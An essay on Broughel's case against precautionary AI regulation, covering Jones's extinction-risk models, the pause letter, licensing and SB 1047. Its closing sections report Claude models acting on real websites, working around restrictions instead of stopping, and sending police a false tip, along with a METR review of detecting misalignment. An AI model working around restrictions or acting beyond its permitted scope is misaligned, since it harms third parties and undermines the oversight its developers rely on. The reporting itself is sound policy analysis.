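Jones has tried to do the calculation that Broughel distrusts. In a footnote to *Rules for Robots*, Broughel lists an early version of this work as part of a literature that is "already getting off on the wrong foot". Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. He made up the 1% to show how the trade-off works. People should keep using the AI as long as

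value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ annual risk

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left-hand side starts at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra income. It eventually reaches 10, at which point they should stop.

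When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with γ. When someone's income doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1 (log utility) and a quarter as much if γ is 2. With γ at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the right-hand side falls to 5, and they should not start at all.

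Jones's other model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the moment people adopt the AI. These are the largest chances of extinction that people should accept:

| Value of γ | 10% growth a year | Unlimited income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, people would accept only a small chance of extinction in exchange for even unlimited income, because income can improve a life only so much. In slides from November, Jones (2025) remarks that people do not need a fourth flat-screen television. But an AI that halved the death rate would double life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and people would accept a chance of extinction above one in four for that gain.

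That result helps Broughel's case because it means restricting AI can do great harm by holding back medical progress. The result depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. As Jones acknowledges, many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risks. Jones also leaves out the option of delaying the AI while researchers make it safer.

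The models also weaken Broughel's reason for setting cost-benefit analysis aside. Jones applies it to extinction and gets definite limits, some cautious and some alarmingly permissive, because he values lives at roughly what people would pay to protect them and gives less weight to the distant future. The problem of Pascal's mugging returns when future people count almost as much as present ones. The acceptable risk then falls towards zero if AI brings no medical gains, but goes above 90% if it does, because future generations would live longer too.

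### What to spend on reducing the risk

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at the usual $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

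In his baseline case, Jones assumes a 1% extinction risk over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. He also assumes that spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. He finds that the best annual budget is then 15.8% of output, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best budget is 8.3%. Neither estimate includes any value for future generations.

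Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output a year, and it was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that 1% would be more than $310 billion a year for the United States, far more than anyone spends now. In a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

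These two reasons for spending nothing correspond to Broughel's two demands for evidence. But Jones lets doubt about the danger or the remedy reduce the budget gradually, while Broughel makes proof a condition for acting. Jones's approach is better suited to a danger that nobody can confirm in advance, but his figures need caution because he chose the range for the effectiveness of spending himself, and no one has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. His model also supports spending on safety, which is a different policy from restricting AI. Broughel himself has suggested that military and intelligence agencies invest more in AI safety research.

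### The exceptions

Broughel has twice described, in different words, the cases in which he would accept precaution. In *Rules for Robots*, he says that the strictest oversight can make sense for risks that are "fairly likely to occur and also devastating and irreversible". His example is AI software that would probably give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens. He thinks the law could reasonably restrict access to it.

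In his 2024 column on SB 1047, Broughel says that the precautionary principle can be appropriate for "clear and imminent existential threats". His examples are restricting public access to enriched uranium and banning the everyday sale of grenade launchers. He does not apply the exception to AI, because he thinks its existential threats are "not obviously imminent", the United States is in a race with China, and the benefits of AI are too large to withhold.

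Taken literally, these are different tests, and the 2024 one is narrower. A pathogen that killed a million people would be devastating and irreversible, but not an existential threat in the column's sense of human extinction. A danger likely to arrive in fifteen years could pass the 2023 test, which has no time limit, but it is not imminent. Few people would call a 5% chance of extinction "fairly likely", so neither test clearly covers it, although many AI researchers think the risk is at least that high.

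However, the 2024 examples do not fit the 2024 test. Grenade launchers cannot wipe out humanity, and governments restrict enriched uranium without waiting for someone to start building a bomb. Both restrictions make sense because misuse would do grave harm and the public loses little by going without. Broughel may have worded the column loosely. If so, his exception is closer to an ordinary comparison of expected harm with lost benefit, and his point about the large benefits of AI belongs in that comparison.

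Imminence would then matter only because a distant danger leaves time to learn more before acting. How much time depends on how long the remedy takes to develop. If a reliable safeguard takes ten years, work on it has to begin at least ten years before the danger arrives.

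## His case against the pause letter, licensing and SB 1047, and the replies

In 2023 and 2024 Broughel applied his standards to a proposed six-month pause in AI development, to licences for AI developers, and to California's SB 1047. He rejected all three, though he liked two of the duties in SB 1047.

### The pause letter

In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose the pause.

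In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel treats the pause letter as a clumsy application of the precautionary principle. He is right that the letter applies the principle, and it does so in the strong form. The signatories wrote that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that the risks will be manageable. They also wanted developers to agree on protocols that would make new systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which is the standard of proof in a criminal trial.

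He objects mainly that the letter does not show that a problem exists, which is the first of his four steps. The signatories wanted to limit the growth of computing power, and he sees "little evidence" that more computing power means more risk.

More computing power generally makes a model more capable, and by 2023 developers had published years of measurements of this effect. It is harder to say whether a more capable model is more dangerous. Some dangers appear only above a certain level of ability, since a model without knowledge of virology can't help anyone make a virus. But a more capable model may also be better at recognising and refusing dangerous requests. The signatories had arguments about this but few data, so Broughel's complaint was fair in 2023. Laboratories went on to train much more powerful models than GPT-4 without pausing, and no catastrophe followed. A signatory could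 reply that the six months were for writing safety rules before later models arrived, so the case for a pause didn't depend on the next model being dangerous.

Broughel also doubts that the signatories were serious, because Elon Musk signed the letter and then started an AI company. But someone can want a pause that binds everybody and still refuse to stop alone. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports a similar position in 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted a worldwide slowdown or temporary pause in the most advanced AI work to be possible, while it went on developing such models. A pause that binds everybody would have to include the developers who would ignore it, and those are the ones Broughel worries about most.

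### Licensing and regulatory capture

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2023 that an independent body should license AI developers, and Microsoft had already called for licences that May. Broughel expects such a body to suffer regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules of the agency that oversees them, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. He says this has happened often in technology, especially at the Federal Communications Commission.

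Even without regulatory capture, a licence favours large firms because much of its cost is fixed. If getting one takes $5 million of legal and technical work, that is 0.5% of a $1 billion budget but half of a $10 million budget.

Broughel's evidence comes mostly from occupational licensing. Economists have found that it keeps people out of jobs and often does little for quality. The comparison fits some AI developers better than others. A hairdresser needs little money to start work, so a licence can be a large part of the cost. A firm training one of the largest models already has to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a licence would add little to that. Licensing would be a bigger obstacle for open-source developers, who let anyone download and modify their models. Many have little money, and they can't promise a regulator that nobody will misuse a copy they no longer control.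 Broughel suspects that some advocates of licensing mainly want to stifle open source, but he has little evidence about their motives.

Large firms have access to lawmakers. The consumer group Public Citizen found that more than 3,400 lobbyists lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, and that corporations and their trade groups had hired 85% of them. *What is up with Anthropic’s public communications?* (June 2024), by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter and supports rules for the largest models, quotes these figures. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which is surprising if safety rules mainly protect large firms. They may have preferred a federal licence they could help design to a state law that let the attorney general sue them.

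Broughel would soften his objection to licensing if advocates presented a clear path to success, made allowances for small businesses and open-source developers, and provided an easy way to repeal the scheme. He suggests sunset clauses, under which a licensing law expires unless legislators renew it, and wants renewal to be difficult without strong evidence that the law is working.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has a similar worry about repeal. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Clark calls policy "a ratchet" because governments rarely give back powers, and says he is increasingly at odds with proposals for licences, though he still wants governments to monitor what AI systems can do. A sunset clause directly addresses the ratchet, but it works badly for rare disasters, because the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show whether a licensing scheme prevented one or was useless.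 Legislators would need other evidence at renewal, such as how many dangerous abilities the required tests had found.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 placed safety duties on developers of "covered models" rather than setting up a licensing scheme. When Mowshowitz described the bill in Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* (2024), it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and any others that matched their performance. Legislators then dropped the performance test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. This reassured small firms, but as algorithms improve, an equally capable model can take less computing power to train and so fall outside the bill.

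Broughel published his column in June 2024, after the State Senate had passed the bill and before the Assembly had finished amending it. Several of the provisions he described changed afterward.

| In Broughel's column | In the amended bill |
|---|---|
| A new regulatory body | A nine-member board, with some duties for an existing state agency |
| A yearly "positive safety determination" by the developer | No such determination, but a published safety plan and a yearly review |
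| Penalties of up to 30% of development costs | 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation that led to harm, 30% for later ones |
| Reports of safety incidents | The same duty, with a deadline of 72 hours |
| The ability to shut a model down | The same duty |

The Carnegie Endowment describes the new board, and Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* lists the fines and deadlines. The first fine for a model trained with $100 million of compute would have been at most $10 million.

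The safety determination was also less demanding than Broughel's column suggests. He describes a developer certifying that the technology is safe, which resembles the strong form of the precautionary principle. But developers who could make the determination were exempt from most of the bill's other duties, and those who could not were still allowed to build the model if they took precautions. The bill later called this a limited duty exemption. In *AI #70*, Mowshowitz complains that critics demanded the removal of an option that could only have made the bill less burdensome, "and got their wish".

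No known reply to the column names Broughel. Mowshowitz discussed the bill at length that June, but his replies, like those of the other supporters below, answer arguments that Broughel shared with many critics. Some of those critics also made claims that Broughel did not. A Brookings article, *Misrepresentations of California's AI Safety Bill* (2024), disputed the claim that the bill would send startup founders to jail, but Broughel mentioned only civil penalties. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (May 2024), Mowshowitz complained that opponents did not acknowledge the risks or suggest other ways to reduce them, though Broughel did both.

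### Behaviour that tests cannot foresee

Broughel divides existential risks from AI into unintended consequences, in which a system escapes human control or fails catastrophically, and intentional misuse. He thinks SB 1047 mostly targeted unintended consequences and would not have handled them well. The science of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend is immature, so a model could pass a rigorous assessment and still behave dangerously later.

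This is true, but an imperfect test can still be worth having. If an assessment catches half of the dangerous models, it halves the number that reach the public. Developers may become overconfident about models that pass, which would reduce the benefit. Mowshowitz replies that the bill never required certainty. He reads the "reasonable assurance" it required in June as an ordinary legal standard, far short of full confidence. Legislators later replaced it with "reasonable care".

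Broughel's point is also hard to reconcile with his demand that regulators demonstrate a problem before they act. Safety assessments are one of the few ways to find evidence of a danger before it hurts anyone. If they can't reveal the danger, regulators have little chance of completing his first step in time.

Broughel thought the duties to report incidents and to be able to shut a model down made the most sense, and both help with dangers that nobody foresaw. But he thought the shutdown duty also created a new risk, because hackers could attack the shutdown switch of an AI system that runs the electricity grid. On a related problem, the final bill required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. It also required them to shut down only the copies they controlled, which addressed one of the main fears about the bill, that open-source developers would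 have to recall copies other people had downloaded.

### Bad actors

Broughel considers misuse the bigger danger, and he says SB 1047 did almost nothing about it because terrorists and hostile governments don't obey safety laws, and many of them are outside California. In his other AI column of 2024, *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks* (Forbes), he argues that people in the wider debate also worry about a Terminator scenario and neglect "the more pressing threat from bad actors".

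But SB 1047 applied to the companies whose models terrorists might use, so it did not depend on terrorists obeying it. Similarly, a law requiring pharmacists to lock up opioids makes theft harder even though thieves ignore the law. The bill required developers to consider whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack infrastructure, and to take reasonable care to prevent it. That requirement is close to Broughel's own exception for software that makes pathogens easy to produce.

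The bill also required developers to protect their models from theft. Broughel himself warns in *Rules for Robots* about hackers who steal advanced AI. Mowshowitz, discussing a report by the research organisation RAND in June 2024, wrote that an attack by the most capable states on any major laboratory "would almost certainly succeed". Good security costs money, and a firm that underinvests in it does not bear all the harm if criminals or a foreign army steal its model. This is the kind of market failure that Broughel says can justify regulation.

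His argument is stronger when applied to people who train their own models. In his 2023 column, he suggests that some AI projects may already be operating in secret. If the law slows responsible companies, the secret projects gain on them. Few criminals could afford a $100 million training run or hide the data centre it needs, but a hostile government could do both, and California can't regulate one.

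### Innovation and the race with China

Broughel warns that SB 1047's burdens would slow innovation and put California's companies at a disadvantage in a global race. He thinks this would be dangerous as well as costly, because those companies may offer the best hope of a superintelligent AI that shares human values. He doesn't estimate the delay or the cost, although his own fourth step requires both.

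AI researchers disagreed about SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote that the bill would "harm our budding AI ecosystem", especially smaller developers, as Fortune (2024) reported. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, called it "a positive and reasonable step" that would make AI safer while encouraging innovation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson strongly supported the bill, though OpenAI, where he had recently finished working on safety, opposed it. His *In Support of SB 1047* (2024) stressed how little the bill asked of developers and how much its sponsor had revised it after consulting almost every faction in AI.

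Many large developers had already promised to do much of what the bill required. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others agreed to assess their models for severe risks, publish risk thresholds, and not release a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Mowshowitz called these commitments "remarkably similar to SB 1047". If the companies meant to keep their promises, a law requiring the same things should not have slowed them much.

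Broughel would prefer that companies make these promises voluntarily, without a law. A company can revise a voluntary test that turns out to be useless in a week, while legislators may need a year to revise a statute. But the company can drop a useful test just as quickly, and it is most tempted to do so when a competitor is about to overtake it. A race with China increases that temptation, so it is also a reason to make the promises binding, at least on American companies.

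The race with China is also a reason for the security rules, because the United States loses its lead if Chinese hackers can copy an American model, however fast its companies innovate. When Samuel Hammond, another critic, wrote that the bill put America's leadership in AI at risk, Mowshowitz offered to bet against it. He would have had a good chance of winning, since the bill covered few models and the fines were small. Broughel's argument about China is stronger against a long pause or a strict licensing scheme.

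### Soldiers and police

Instead of SB 1047, Broughel wants the armed forces and law enforcement to take "preemptive measures", as they do against terrorism. He proposes in his column specialised forces to watch for AI threats and more information sharing between allies. He regards protection from existential threats as a core function of government and thinks the bill was wrong to hand it to private companies. He thinks most of the work belongs at the federal level.

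OpenAI also said that rules on biological and nuclear weapons were a federal matter. A reader commenting on *Guide to SB 1047* feared that a vague clause about "other grave harms" would give one state a veto over every frontier model in the country. These are good reasons to prefer a federal law to a state one, but not to leave developers unregulated.

Broughel's alternative is itself precautionary, because soldiers and police would act before anyone has done harm. Specialised surveillance forces also threaten civil liberties, which he worries about elsewhere. All of these forces would need to know what the newest models can do, and developers find that out first. The incident reports he praised would have helped supply that information, so his plan and SB 1047 could have worked together.

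### The veto and the 2025 law

Both houses of the legislature passed an amended SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing, which is close to what Broughel asks for. But Newsom rejected waiting for harm, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". After the veto, the Carnegie Endowment noted that many companies had agreed to test their models before release but that no law required them to.

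The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, later introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. It drops SB 1047's shutdown duty but requires large developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. Wiener discussed what he had learned from the veto with two legal scholars on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025).

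SB 53 is much closer to Broughel's preferences than SB 1047 was. It relies on disclosure, which *Rules for Robots* recommends trying before stricter rules, and it keeps the incident reports. He might still object that California acted before anyone had demonstrated a catastrophic risk. Supporters can answer that publishing and reporting impose little burden and produce the evidence he wants. The federal framework for evaluating frontier models, which President Trump set up by executive order in 2026, is voluntary, according to Transformer.

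### Whether the early signs came

Broughel is patient about catastrophic risk because he presumes that early signs would come first, and because he judged in 2024 that the threats were not obviously imminent. His main texts on AI all predate the events of 2026, so he could not test either claim against them.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found from public evidence that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker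 model.

Anthropic's decision to restrict its model strongly supports Broughel's case for private governance. The company noticed a danger and gave defenders time to prepare, and the public waited only about two months for a comparable model. But the restriction was voluntary, and SB 53 would not have forced another company with the same model to hold it back. The jump in ability also came ahead of the trend, so an official who had planned for steady progress would have had seven months less to prepare. This weakens Broughel's case for waiting, because a dangerous ability can arrive sooner than forecasters expect, though it doesn't mean extinction is imminent.

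Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes the other kind of danger. During tests and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, but the police system marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

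These look like the early signs Broughel presumed would appear while the harm was still small. They also show how easily people can miss such signs. According to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*, the police learned of the false tip only after two months, a delay they called "unacceptable". SB 53 would probably not have required a report to the state, because its definition of a critical incident mostly involves death, injury or a clear increase in catastrophic risk. Anyone who relies on early signs should want developers to report small incidents as well, which goes further than California's law.

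METR published the most useful evidence later that month, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct. More than two years after Broughel's column, independent specialists still thought this kind of catastrophe unlikely in the near term, at least from one leading company's models.

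METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards or to Anthropic's training. Capabilities are improving quickly, so the risk could rise even if precautions stay the same. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Broughel's advice to wait for signs depends on someone being able to detect them, and METR doubts that a leading developer can do so reliably.
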